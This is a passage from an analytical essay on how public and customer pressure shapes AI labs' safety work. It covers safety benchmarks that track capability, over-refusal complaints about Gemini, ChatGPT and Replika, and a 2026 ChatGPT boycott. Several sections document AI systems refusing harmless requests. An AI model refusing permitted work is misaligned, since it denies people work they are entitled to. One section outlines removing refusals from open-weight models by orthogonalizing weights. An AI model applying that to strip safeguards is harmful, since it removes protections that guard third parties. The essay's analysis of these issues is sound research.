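| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
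| WMDP, biology questions | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks closely tracked general capability. ETHICS tracked it about as closely as the mathematics sections of the two main American college-entrance exams track each other, for which Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82. A lab could raise its score on such a benchmark just by training a bigger model, then report the result as a safety improvement. In the worked example, it would gain *p* for work it was going to do anyway.

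Ren and colleagues name public relations as one cause, and write that companies do this most under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. That is close to the main claim of the suspicious view, but their data are about benchmarks and can't reveal motives. Their one concrete example is a set of bias questions that Google DeepMind had reported as a safety measure, although scores on it had a 0.77 correlation with capability and its creators had included it only for comparison with a harder set. They also blame researchers who dress up their work for grant-makers, and a habit of counting anything a safety team produces as safety research.

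A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever made it improve. But users can't tell from the score whether the lab made any special effort on safety. The labs with the most capable models may also have done the most safety work, in which case some of the correlation would reflect that work.

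Resistance to jailbreaks was one of the things that did not improve as models became more capable, so a lab that wanted a better score had to work on it directly. This counts against the view that refusals are only for show.

### After 2024

Those figures are for models now several generations old, but the criticism of benchmarks still applies. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses the safetywashing study as a template for auditing claims about what AI can do.

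Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% tested only for risks researchers already knew about, such as standard jailbreaks, and just two looked for wholly unforeseen behaviour. About 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which count a rude answer and a dangerous one equally. They warn that such numbers can satisfy scholars, companies and the media while missing what matters to the people at risk.

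A refusal rate is a poor measure of harm, partly because it doesn't account for how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of requests the model did not refuse by how often such requests appear in real conversations. They estimated that it would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a hateful or toxic one about once in 15,000. These estimates don't measure how much damage each answer would do.

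A benchmark can also reward a model for calling everything unsafe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides which are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

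Which models looked safest also depended on the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, did best of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless. Its good AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, since an agent scores well on that measure whether it refuses a harmful task or is unable to finish it.

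This weakens the reassuring point about outside observers, because an audience that judges labs by a bad benchmark may believe it is rewarding substantive effort when it is only rewarding another form of visible effort (*v*).

### What visible safeguards achieve

Defenders of visible safeguards can reply that refusals prevent harm too. Many people who ask a chatbot for something dangerous are curious, angry or drunk, and a refusal may make them give up. Wang and colleagues provide some indirect support for this view, finding that models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist a separate set of jailbreak prompts. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for general knowledge, though the plausible range is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so the result is little evidence about safety in general, but it suggests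 that refusals reflect a fairly stable trait of a model.

If deterrence makes visible effort prevent twice as much harm as the worked example assumed, harm reduction becomes 2*v* + 4*s*. That equals 2.4 whether *p* is 1 or 1.2, so the extra pressure makes no difference. In general, when *k* is 0.5, pressure backfires only if hidden effort prevents more than twice as much harm per unit as visible effort.

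That seems unlikely for insults and impulsive requests, where the refusal provides most of the protection. It is more plausible for a skilled attacker, who learns from each refusal to try something else, and for dangers that don't begin with a user's request. So the suspicious view is probably strongest for the severe risks that labs' safety frameworks are meant to cover. Deterrence also depends on what users believe a refusal means, which experiments can test.

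The other reply is that visible work can make hidden work easier. A lab that builds a classifier to block requests has to define misuse, collect examples and hire people who understand the subject, all of which help with monitoring that no customer sees. Delaney and colleagues add that a company with a good reputation for safety will probably find it easier to attract talented staff. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, when doing one task makes another easier, the employer should offer a larger bonus for the task it can measure.

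In the worked example, this makes *k* negative. If *k* is −0.25, raising *p* from 1 to 1.2 increases visible effort from 1.23 to 1.44, substantive effort from 0.91 to 0.96, and harm reduction from 4.85 to 5.28. Public pressure for visible safeguards would then lead to more substantive ones as well.

This is more believable over years than over weeks, and it requires managers to let the new staff do the work the public can't see. Staff who joined because of the lab's reputation may at least notice if that work isn't done, and a lab that needs to keep them has a reason to value it.

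## The view that users punish caution

The worked example in the last section assumed that refusals earn a lab a reward. Onlookers may approve of refusals, but users whose harmless questions are blocked usually don't, and they are often paying customers. If customers' anger outweighs onlookers' approval, *p* is negative and each refusal hurts the lab.

In the model, the lab would then give up refusals but do 0.6 units of hidden work instead of 0.13, and it would prevent more harm than it did when *p* was 1 (2.4, against 1.47). But hidden safety work often leads to something users can see. A team that studies how attackers misuse a model will sooner or later want to block requests or close accounts, and some of the people it stops will be innocent. People who think users punish caution believe that this everyday annoyance is the strongest pressure on labs, and that it pushes them to loosen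 their safeguards.

### Who notices a safeguard

In a hypothetical example, a lab gets a million requests a day on sensitive subjects, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its classifier blocks 90% of the dangerous requests and 2% of the harmless ones. That comes to 900 dangerous requests and 19,980 harmless ones, or about 22 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

The lab could retune the classifier to block only 1% of harmless requests, but it would then catch only 80% of the dangerous ones. Each day, the classifier would block nearly 10,000 fewer harmless requests, and the chatbot would answer 100 more dangerous ones. Managers would see fewer complaints in their support inbox, but they would probably never learn about the additional dangerous answers unless one led to harm that somebody traced back to the chatbot.

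Drug regulators are often said to face the opposite pressure, toward caution. A patient harmed by an approved drug can be identified and may sue, while patients who died waiting for approval show up only in statistics, so critics accuse the regulators of being too slow. Whether caution is unpopular therefore depends on whose losses people can see, and with chatbots it is usually the refused user's.

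### Treating adults as adults

Many people who object to refusals think the refusals are wrong, and would resent being called merely annoyed. They mainly object to paternalism, or interfering with someone's choices for her own good. They argue that a competent adult can decide for herself what to read and write, and that the lab substitutes its judgement for hers while knowing almost nothing about who is asking or why.

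A thread on OpenAI's community forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, called for the kind of adult mode that OpenAI later shelved. One user was writing fan fiction with ChatGPT when an interruption stopped them from describing a hug between two characters. The user, a parent, supported protecting minors but wrote, "let adults use it as adults, please." Another subscriber wrote that the filtering went far beyond safety and was "silencing legitimate artistic expression."

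*You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering* gives a stronger example for the argument about access to information. In it, a developer described a tool, built on Google's Gemini models, that turned rape survivors' own accounts into structured reports for the police, a lawyer or a therapist. Survivors could switch off the app's own filters, but a new version of Gemini stopped the app from working properly. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* identified the developer as Jack Darcy, of Brisbane, and reported that the update seemed to have disabled the settings that let developers adjust Gemini's filters. It is hard to say whom Gemini's refusals protected, since the survivors already knew what was in the text.

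The charge of paternalism applies only to choices that mainly affect the person making them. Refusing to help someone attack a hospital's network protects other people, and few objectors want children to have the same access as adults. Adults in a crisis are a harder case, because someone who asks about suicide methods may be glad a week later that she didn't get an answer.

Objectors also point out that the information is often available elsewhere. This is a good reason to think a refusal prevents little harm, but it also means the user loses less when refused. A chatbot mainly adds patience and tailored answers, which a novelist and an attacker both want.

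### Replika gives in

Replika, a companion app made by Luka, is the usual example. Many of its users had romantic relationships with their chatbots, and paying subscribers could have erotic conversations with them. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. That month Luka removed erotic role-play for all users.

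Users reacted with grief as well as anger. Many wrote that their companion's personality was gone, and the moderators of the app's Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March Luka partly gave in and offered the old version again, but only to people who had joined before February.

This case fits the view that users punish caution quite well. The protesters were paying customers who were strongly attached to the product, and they got a safeguard reversed in under two months. But Luka had also taken away something it had sold them, so the protest also fits the view that public pressure holds companies to their promises. And the people the safeguard might have protected were represented by Italy's regulator, which fined Luka €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had lacked age checks.

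### What the Keep4o movement asked for

The Keep4o movement was a larger protest of the same kind. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed the older model. Users protested, and OpenAI restored it. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation from the model the user had chosen to a different one. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

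The dispute was partly about safety. OpenAI had withdrawn an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and it listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-5. OpenAI also switched models during emotional conversations as a safeguard, and people who knew GPT-4o's manner could tell when it happened.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (August 2026), Wu studied what the protesters wanted, using 61,846 public X posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Wu left out replies, reposts and quote posts.

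GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model the protesters were defending, coded the posts using a codebook that Wu had revised over several rounds of trial coding. It first set aside 4,427 posts that had too little content to interpret, such as strings of hashtags. It then labelled the remaining 57,419 in three passes, one for the main theme, one for any reasons given and one for any demands made. Wu also ran a second search for posts that the model had missed in categories with unclear boundaries.

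Just under half of the remaining posts, 27,560, made a specific demand. The table gives the four most common demands. A post could make up to three, so the shares overlap.

| Demand | Posts | Share of posts with a demand | Share of all coded posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability from the company | 12,748 | 46.3% | 22.2% |
| Restoring or keeping access to GPT-4o | 11,613 | 42.1% | 20.2% |
| An end to interventions in the model's behaviour | 5,746 | 20.9% | 10.0% |
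| More autonomy for users | 5,463 | 19.8% | 9.5% |

Only the demand to end interventions is directly about loosening safeguards, and it covers complaints about system settings and switching between models as well as safety mechanisms. Autonomy meant control over which model one uses, including the right to refuse a forced switch.

The most common demand was for accountability. Wu counted a post in this category only if it asked for something specific, such as an explanation of a major change or an answer to users' concerns, rather than just expressing anger at OpenAI. The company could have met much of this demand without loosening any safeguards, which counts against citing Keep4o as proof that users punish caution.

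People who objected to the interventions mostly complained about a worse product. In 39% of their posts, they argued that the replacements were not good enough, and in 30% they praised GPT-4o's style or the quality of its answers. They appealed to users' rights in only 15% of posts, compared with 50% for people who asked for the autonomy to choose their own model.

These shares are provisional. Wu has so far tested only the labels for reasons, by having five AI models and one person recode 200 posts. The models' agreement on the six main reasons ranged from 0.64 to 0.76 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels for demands, including those in the table, have not been tested this way. The average account posted almost ten times, so a few very active users could account for much of any category.

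The protesters won in August 2025 but lost in February 2026. They posted most around the time they lost, so the number of posts alone evidently doesn't decide what OpenAI does.

### Gemini's filters and its rating

A report about Google is weaker evidence than it first appears. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), published by The AI Downside, a website that collects complaints about AI, reports that Google tightened the filters in its Gemini phone app around 26 August without telling anyone, and that the app's rating on Google's Play Store then fell from 4.66 stars to 3.86. The article attributes the rating figures to MWM, a company that tracks apps. It gives two dates for one of the forum posts it relies on, and the later date is the day after the article appeared.

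The app's overall rating can't have fallen that far in two weeks if it was a plain average. In early August AppGoblin's *Google Gemini* listed 40.7 million Play Store ratings with an average of 4.57, and about 646,000 new ones a week. Pulling an average of 4.66 down to 3.86 would take *n* one-star ratings, where

40.7 million × (4.66 − 3.86) = *n* × (3.86 − 1)

This gives an *n* of about 11.4 million, or four months of only one-star ratings. The reported figures are more likely averages of recent reviews, and people with a grievance are more likely to write reviews.

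MWM's *Google Gemini v1.2026.2171801 Fuels User Backlash with Increased AI Hallucinations* (2026) reported that Gemini's iPhone rating had also fallen in June, from 3.66 to 2.87. But MWM blamed hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), missing image-editing tools and a layout bug in Arabic, and did not mention filters. Its figures can't have been the overall rating either, because AppFollow's *Google Gemini* shows an average of 4.7 over nearly 2.3 million ratings on a listing last updated in late September.

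Users also had other complaints in August. Three weeks before the reported change, Israel Hayom's *Is Google deliberately dumbing down Gemini* (2026) described crashes, endless "Thinking..." messages and Hebrew answers that switched to Arabic halfway through. Even if recent reviews got much worse at the end of the month, the filters may have had little to do with it, so the rating is poor evidence that users punished Google for caution.

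Google's developer forum has better evidence, although it concerns AI Studio, a website where people try out Gemini models, not the phone app. In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today*, a thread with more than 300 replies, users dated a change to about 11 March 2026. The filter used to stop an answer partway and leave the text on the screen, but now it erased the whole answer, and users still lost part of their daily allowance. They reported that it had blocked a scene of a baby eating ice cream, and a question containing the digit 2 that went through once the user spelled out the number. An Iranian user found that requests blocked in Persian were accepted in English.

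Some of them did use the product less. One had cut back from three or four hours a day to about one, and often no longer paid for more once the free allowance ran out. Another had moved to Claude, but listed a broken input window, a change to how the site handled pasted text and the removal of a favourite model before mentioning the filter. Complaints about other labs show a similar mix of reasons. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, objected that newer Claude models kept suspecting him of bad intentions, but he had already been thinking of moving to Gemini because it was better value. With such mixed reasons, it is hard to say how many customers a lab loses because of its safeguards.

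One user objected to the paternalism on contractual grounds. Google tells developers in its terms, "You are responsible for determining the necessary and appropriate safety settings," but the filter overrode the settings they chose. In this user's view, Google was making customers take responsibility while keeping the final say.

Google's long silence annoyed people about as much as the filter did. One user asked whether users had any say, "or will the reaction follow only with a decrease in revenue?" That summer, another user thought the filter had become milder and guessed that Google had responded to the criticism. Others in the thread still found it erratic, and some had suspected a bug from the start. If they were right, Google hadn't chosen to be cautious, and users were punishing it for poor engineering.

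### Proving your age

Age limits burden people they aren't meant to protect. Anthropic restricted Claude to adults in September 2026, according to The AI Downside's *'I'll Simply Cancel'* (2026), which collects reactions from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Users there expected to have to prove their age. One wrote that if Anthropic demanded identification, "I'll simply cancel and use an open model." Another pointed out that the company couldn't work out their name and address from their chats, but would learn both from their identity document.

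Both comments objected to what adults would have to hand over to keep children off Claude, not to keeping children off it. The person who threatened to cancel was barely using the subscription any more, so the threat is weaker than it sounds. The article covered only the week's most striking complaints, so it can't show how common they were.

Teenagers will probably dislike Anthropic's rule excluding them. Their parents might approve, but those who do have little reason to post about it.

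### A model that "doesn't say no"

The Hacker News user was referring to an open model, one whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Anyone with the right hardware can run such a model and alter it, for example to stop it from refusing requests.

Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, sells AI models with their refusals removed and advertises AI that "doesn't say no" (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). Its latest model, launched at the end of August 2026, is a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. The company removed the refusals with a technique called orthogonalization. Engineers usually do this by comparing a model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it accepts, then editing the weights to suppress the difference. Abliteration says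 this leaves the model's reasoning and coding ability unchanged.

Abliteration advertises the model for offensive cybersecurity work and for testing other AI systems. Wright thinks the model is aimed at developers who are tired of safeguards that trigger too easily, especially Anthropic's, after many customers complained about Claude Fable 5. But an Abliteration spokesperson said that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

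Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it alarming that American companies could sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen expected a grey market in models stripped of their safeguards.

One start-up is evidence that its founders expect demand, but not that there is much of it. Still, it adds a safety argument to the case against over-refusal. If a cautious lab refuses to help a security tester with a legitimate job, and she switches to a model with almost no safeguards, the lab loses a customer and can no longer see what she does. A determined attacker can switch too, so the lab's refusal prevents less harm than it seems to.

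### A vocal minority?

One objection is that the people who complain are few and unusual. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and Wu warns that the posts can't represent the views of everyone who used GPT-4o. People who are content with a chatbot's limits rarely post about them.

Polls suggest that the wider public favours caution in general. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this meant slower progress. But the question was about rules for an industry. Someone can support those rules and still be furious when a chatbot refuses to write a scene with a hug, and the lab will hear that complaint.

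A small group can also matter if it spends a lot or is hard to replace, as with Replika's subscribers. Labs can measure this much better than outsiders, since they know who cancelled and which of their requests the model had refused.

Business customers want different things. A travel agency with a chatbot on its website would probably accept some needless refusals to avoid an embarrassing answer. Darcy, also a business customer, wanted Gemini to refuse less. Developers like him mostly ask for control over the settings, which would let the agency have strict filters and the survivors' app have looser ones. Giving developers that control would also make the lab depend on each developer's judgement.

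The best evidence against the view is that labs have kept tightening safeguards where identifiable people were harmed. In April 2026 Google made Gemini show distressed users a crisis-hotline button that stays on screen for the whole conversation, and trained it to avoid "confirming false beliefs". This came a month after the family of a man who had died by suicide sued the company (Tech Brew, *Google Gemini beefs up mental health support*, 2026).

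OpenAI went further in the autumn, announcing that ChatGPT would stop giving details of the weapons used in mass attacks and how to obtain them, and could end a conversation with someone fixated on violence. It also planned to tell parents when it suspended a teenager's account for repeatedly pursuing the subject. Marteklas (2026), in *OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce*, attributed the changes to pressure from regulators, the media and campaign groups. She suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted legal protection, but thought the restrictions were needed and overdue.

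Families can sue and campaigners can publish tests because they can connect a particular conversation to a particular person. That connection is much harder to make for a cyberattack or a pathogen that someone developed with a model's help, and impossible for one that a classifier prevented. Pressure to loosen safeguards therefore probably meets the least public resistance on the most severe risks. Governments can provide some of that resistance, as the US government did in June when it issued an order against Fable 5 before there was a victim.

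## Whether customers leave, and for how long

In February 2026 the US government wanted Anthropic to be less cautious, the opposite of what it wanted in June, and the dispute led to a boycott of ChatGPT. The boycott is the best test so far of whether customers leave a lab over its safeguards, because Anthropic and OpenAI took visibly different positions within about a day of each other, customers can switch between their chatbots fairly easily, and several companies track how many people use them.

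### Anthropic refuses, OpenAI signs

Anthropic supplied Claude to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, without those limits.

Anthropic's chief executive refused on 26 February to remove the limits. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that the law had not kept up with AI. Officials can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be necessary but current models were too unreliable for them. By his account, the Pentagon had threatened to drop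 Anthropic, to label it a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's products within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Hours later Sam Altman, who had earlier supported Anthropic's position, announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the deal was worth up to $200 million and that some users accused OpenAI of opportunism.

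OpenAI published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February and added to them on 2 March.

| Subject | Terms on 28 February | Terms on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their "private information", as consistent with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with existing law |
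| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | The surveillance ban covers it |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | No exclusion in the extracts | The Pentagon affirms that they won't use the service; they would need a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |

The second row matters most. SiliconANGLE (2026), drawing on Axios' *Scoop* (2026), explained that the phrase "private information" did not stop the Pentagon from using data it had bought from brokers. Amodei had described this gap four days earlier. The new wording closes much of it, but because it says "intentionally" and "deliberate", people could still dispute whether it covers Americans whose data turns up in a search for someone else. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's muddled statements that week raised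 further questions about how far it would cooperate with the government.

The weapons clause is weaker than it looks, because it forbids only what law or policy already forbids, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes to them would not loosen the contract. OpenAI also argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, while the contract allows only cloud access.

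### The first weekend

A campaign called QuitGPT started in January, before the Pentagon deal. Some of its supporters objected to OpenAI president Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political group, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. The deal gave the campaign a much larger audience. A Reddit post urging people to cancel ChatGPT got 30,000 upvotes, users shared guides to moving their accounts to Claude, and on 3 March demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters.

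Most of the early figures come from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that 295% more Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app on Saturday 28 February than on the day before. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days, and Claude became the top app in Apple's US store. ChatGPT's US downloads fell 13% on Saturday, but they had risen 14% on Friday, so they returned to about Thursday's level.

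Lee compares the 295% rise with an average daily change of 9% over the previous 30 days. The 9% is probably an average of rises and falls, because steady growth of 9% a day would have multiplied uninstalls by 13 in a month. If a number doubles one day and halves the next, its average daily change is +25%, even though it is back where it started. Uninstalls therefore already varied a lot from day to day, but a near-quadrupling was still far outside the normal range.

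None of these percentages gives a number of people. Lee's post doesn't give the number of Americans who usually delete ChatGPT each day. A 295% rise means 39,500 deletions if that number is 10,000, and 395,000 if it is 100,000.

One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store show why a percentage increase is hard to judge without a base. They rose 775% on Saturday, a figure that also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. Lee adds that they doubled on Sunday and rose another 480% on Monday, to just over 5,000. Working backwards from that count gives about 860 reviews on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday. The 775% increase was therefore about 380 reviews, while Monday's smaller percentage increase was more than 4,000.

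Uninstalls can be estimated only relative to their usual rate. Sensor Tower's later summary in *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) shows US uninstalls of ChatGPT peaking at roughly three times their average in the week of 9 to 15 March. If they ran at that rate for the whole 16 days from 28 February, ChatGPT would have had about 32 ordinary days' worth of extra uninstalls. This is noticeable, but some of those people had probably hardly used the app. Deleting it also doesn't cancel a subscription or stop anyone from using the website.

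ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell by 13% that Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but this left them only 2% lower than a week earlier. Much of the fall was probably the usual weekend drop.

QuitGPT's own total is even harder to use. QuitGPT said that more than 2.5 million people had taken part, but FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that this included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT, or only shared news of the boycott on social media. A figure of 1.5 million also circulated, but without a breakdown it is no more useful for counting cancellations.

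### Claude kept its new users

By Huang's count, Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March. But Claude's use mostly didn't drop back soon afterwards, which suggests the boycott was more than a passing enthusiasm.

| Measure of Claude's use | Before the boycott | March 2026 | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of daily US chatbot app users | About 4% (February) | 10% | 14.4% (August) | Apptopia |
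| Share of visits that chatbots send to other websites | 0.92% (January) | 2.91% | 2.66% (April) | TechRadar |
| Visits to Claude's website, worldwide | 290 million (February) | 614 million | 1.25 billion (October) | Momentic |

The first row comes from the monthly briefs of Apptopia, another firm that tracks apps. In the April brief, Apptopia's head of research said that Claude's jump in March "looks like a step function, not a trend line". By Sensor Tower's count, which covers people on both apps and the web, Claude's US share rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May.

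The second row shows the only measure that soon fell. The figures come from the web-traffic firm Statcounter and appeared in TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026). Claude's share of referrals peaked at 3.6% in the third week of March, and by April it had lost about a third of what it had gained since January. Statcounter's chief executive called the spike a case study in adoption driven by news, and had expected some of it to fade. Referrals are a rough guide to use, since a chatbot sends people to other sites only when it gives them links. Search Engine Land (2026) described a month in which ChatGPT's referrals fell by half, probably because of a change to the model.

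According to Apptopia, Claude's US daily users peaked in June and had fallen 12.4% by August. By then, its monthly downloads were 57% below their March high, but its share was still more than three times its February level.

### ChatGPT was already losing share

The boycott is much harder to see in ChatGPT's own figures. Digital Applied (2026) gives Sensor Tower's estimates of its worldwide share as 65.3% in December 2024, 52.8% in December 2025 and 46.4% in May 2026. ChatGPT lost 12.5 points in 2025, or just over one a month. Five more months at that pace would have brought it to 47.6% by May, so only about 1.2 points of the fall go beyond the earlier trend. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution*, the share had fallen steadily since September 2025. If most of the 2025 loss came after that, the share was already falling faster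 than the yearly average just before the boycott, and even less of the later fall could be due to the boycott.

Worldwide market share is also too coarse a measure to show a boycott of this size. In May, ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million, according to *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time* (2026). Those numbers imply a total of nearly 2.4 billion. If all 2.5 million people in QuitGPT's count had left ChatGPT for Claude and never returned, ChatGPT's share would have dropped by about 0.1 percentage points.

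Apptopia's US figures should be more sensitive. ChatGPT's share of daily app users fell from 45.3% in January to 42% in February, 38.7% in March and 38.1% in April. The drop in March, the month of the boycott, was about 3.3 points, roughly the same as in February, when the boycott had barely begun. The whole market grew 5% in March, so ChatGPT's daily users fell by only about 3%. Its downloads rose by 8% that month.

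Most of Claude's new users seem to have kept ChatGPT too. In its June brief, Apptopia reported that 58.3% of Claude's US mobile users also used ChatGPT in January and 65.8% did in May, and concluded that Claude wasn't taking ChatGPT's customers. If people had been leaving ChatGPT for Claude, that percentage should have fallen. Some evidence suggests a partial switch, though. In its July brief, Apptopia found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. In the other three pairs of apps it examined, people who tried a rival then spent more time in the app they already had.

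### Advertising, coding and Google

Several other things were drawing people away from ChatGPT, and some of them happened at almost the same time as the boycott.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and Anthropic mocked the decision in its Super Bowl commercials that month. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before the commercials and stayed in the top ten after them. Most of its rise therefore came before the Pentagon dispute came to a head. Both companies were spending heavily to attract users. Huang estimates that Anthropic spent nearly 13 times as much on US advertising in the first quarter as it had a year earlier, and OpenAI at least nine times as much.

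Claude was also popular for work, above all programming. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) puts Anthropic's share of the AI coding market at 54% and OpenAI's at 21%. Someone who uses Claude at the office may well install it on their phone for reasons unrelated to surveillance. Apptopia's March brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), credited Claude's rise largely to "product advancement and app install campaigns". The share of Claude's users who stopped using it each month had fallen from 55% to 36% in the six months to February, a sign that people already liked it better.

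This explanation works well for February, when Claude's US share more than doubled, but less well for March, when daily users rose by another 167% and downloads nearly tripled. The dispute probably brought many people to an app that was by then good enough to keep them.

Google took more of ChatGPT's market share in 2025 than Anthropic did, without taking part in the dispute. Gemini comes with Android phones and Google's search and office products. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini's share of the US app market rose from 14.7% to 25.2% between January 2025 and January 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 69.1% to 45.3%. Gemini's share then stayed at around 25% through April, so Gemini can't account for ChatGPT's losses that spring.

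### Grok and the undressed images

Grok had grown even faster, from 1.6% of the US app market to 15.2% over the same twelve months, although xAI set looser limits on sexual content than OpenAI did. The scandal over Grok's images of undressed people broke around the turn of the year, but its market share in February was 15.3%. This suggests that customers don't reliably and quickly leave labs with weak safeguards.

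Most of that growth came before the scandal, so it doesn't show that users approved of the images. Grok also gets users through X who may never have compared it with other chatbots. But the bans came from governments, and American users stayed at first.

Grok did lose users later. Its share fell to 13.5% in March, and its daily US users fell by 28.2% between April and June, with casual users apparently leaving first. The scandal might have contributed, but people who objected to OpenAI's contract deleted ChatGPT within a day, and it would be strange for people offended by the images to wait until spring. Many of the people harmed by the images weren't Grok customers, so they couldn't leave.

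### Telling a boycott from a trend

The most useful data would track individual users. OpenAI could count how many people in the US who deleted the app between 28 February and 15 March were using ChatGPT again 30, 90 and 180 days later, and do the same for people who deleted it in January. If the later group returned more slowly, the difference would be a fair estimate of how long the boycott lasted.

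The comparison with January is necessary because people often stop using chatbots. Apptopia's May brief found that half of casual users stop using AI apps in a given month, and that about a quarter of lapsed users return each month. If the boycotters came back at that rate, 58% would have returned within three months.

OpenAI has not published anything like this. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that message volume grew in every age group in the first quarter, and it didn't mention the boycott. A quarterly worldwide total could easily hide a bad month in the US.

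Surveys could help show why customers switch. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) provides a baseline from 17 to 23 February, days before the deal, when 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT and 6% said they used Claude. Repeating the same questions would show how use had changed, and asking people why they had switched would show how much the Pentagon had to do with it.

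Until then, comparing the US with other countries is a rough test of whether the boycott lasted. The dispute was about an American contract and the surveillance of Americans, so a lasting boycott should have hurt ChatGPT more in the US than elsewhere. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) reports US and worldwide visits, using estimates from the web-traffic firm Similarweb. In October 2026, ChatGPT's website had 14% more US visits than a year earlier, but about 5% fewer visits from the rest of the world, calculated by subtracting US visits from the worldwide totals. Claude's visits grew nearly fivefold in the US and about sevenfold in other countries. Both results are the opposite of what a lasting American boycott would produce.

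The test isn't conclusive, because Claude started from a larger base in the US, much else happened during the year, and visits don't measure the number of users. It does suggest that by autumn ChatGPT had more than made up whatever it lost in March. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, up from 900 million in February. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had a record 61 billion sessions on the web and apps that month, after a largely flat year, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

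Claude's web visits rose 24% in October, its best month since March. There was no boycott then, but Anthropic had released three new models since late September.

### Too small to matter?

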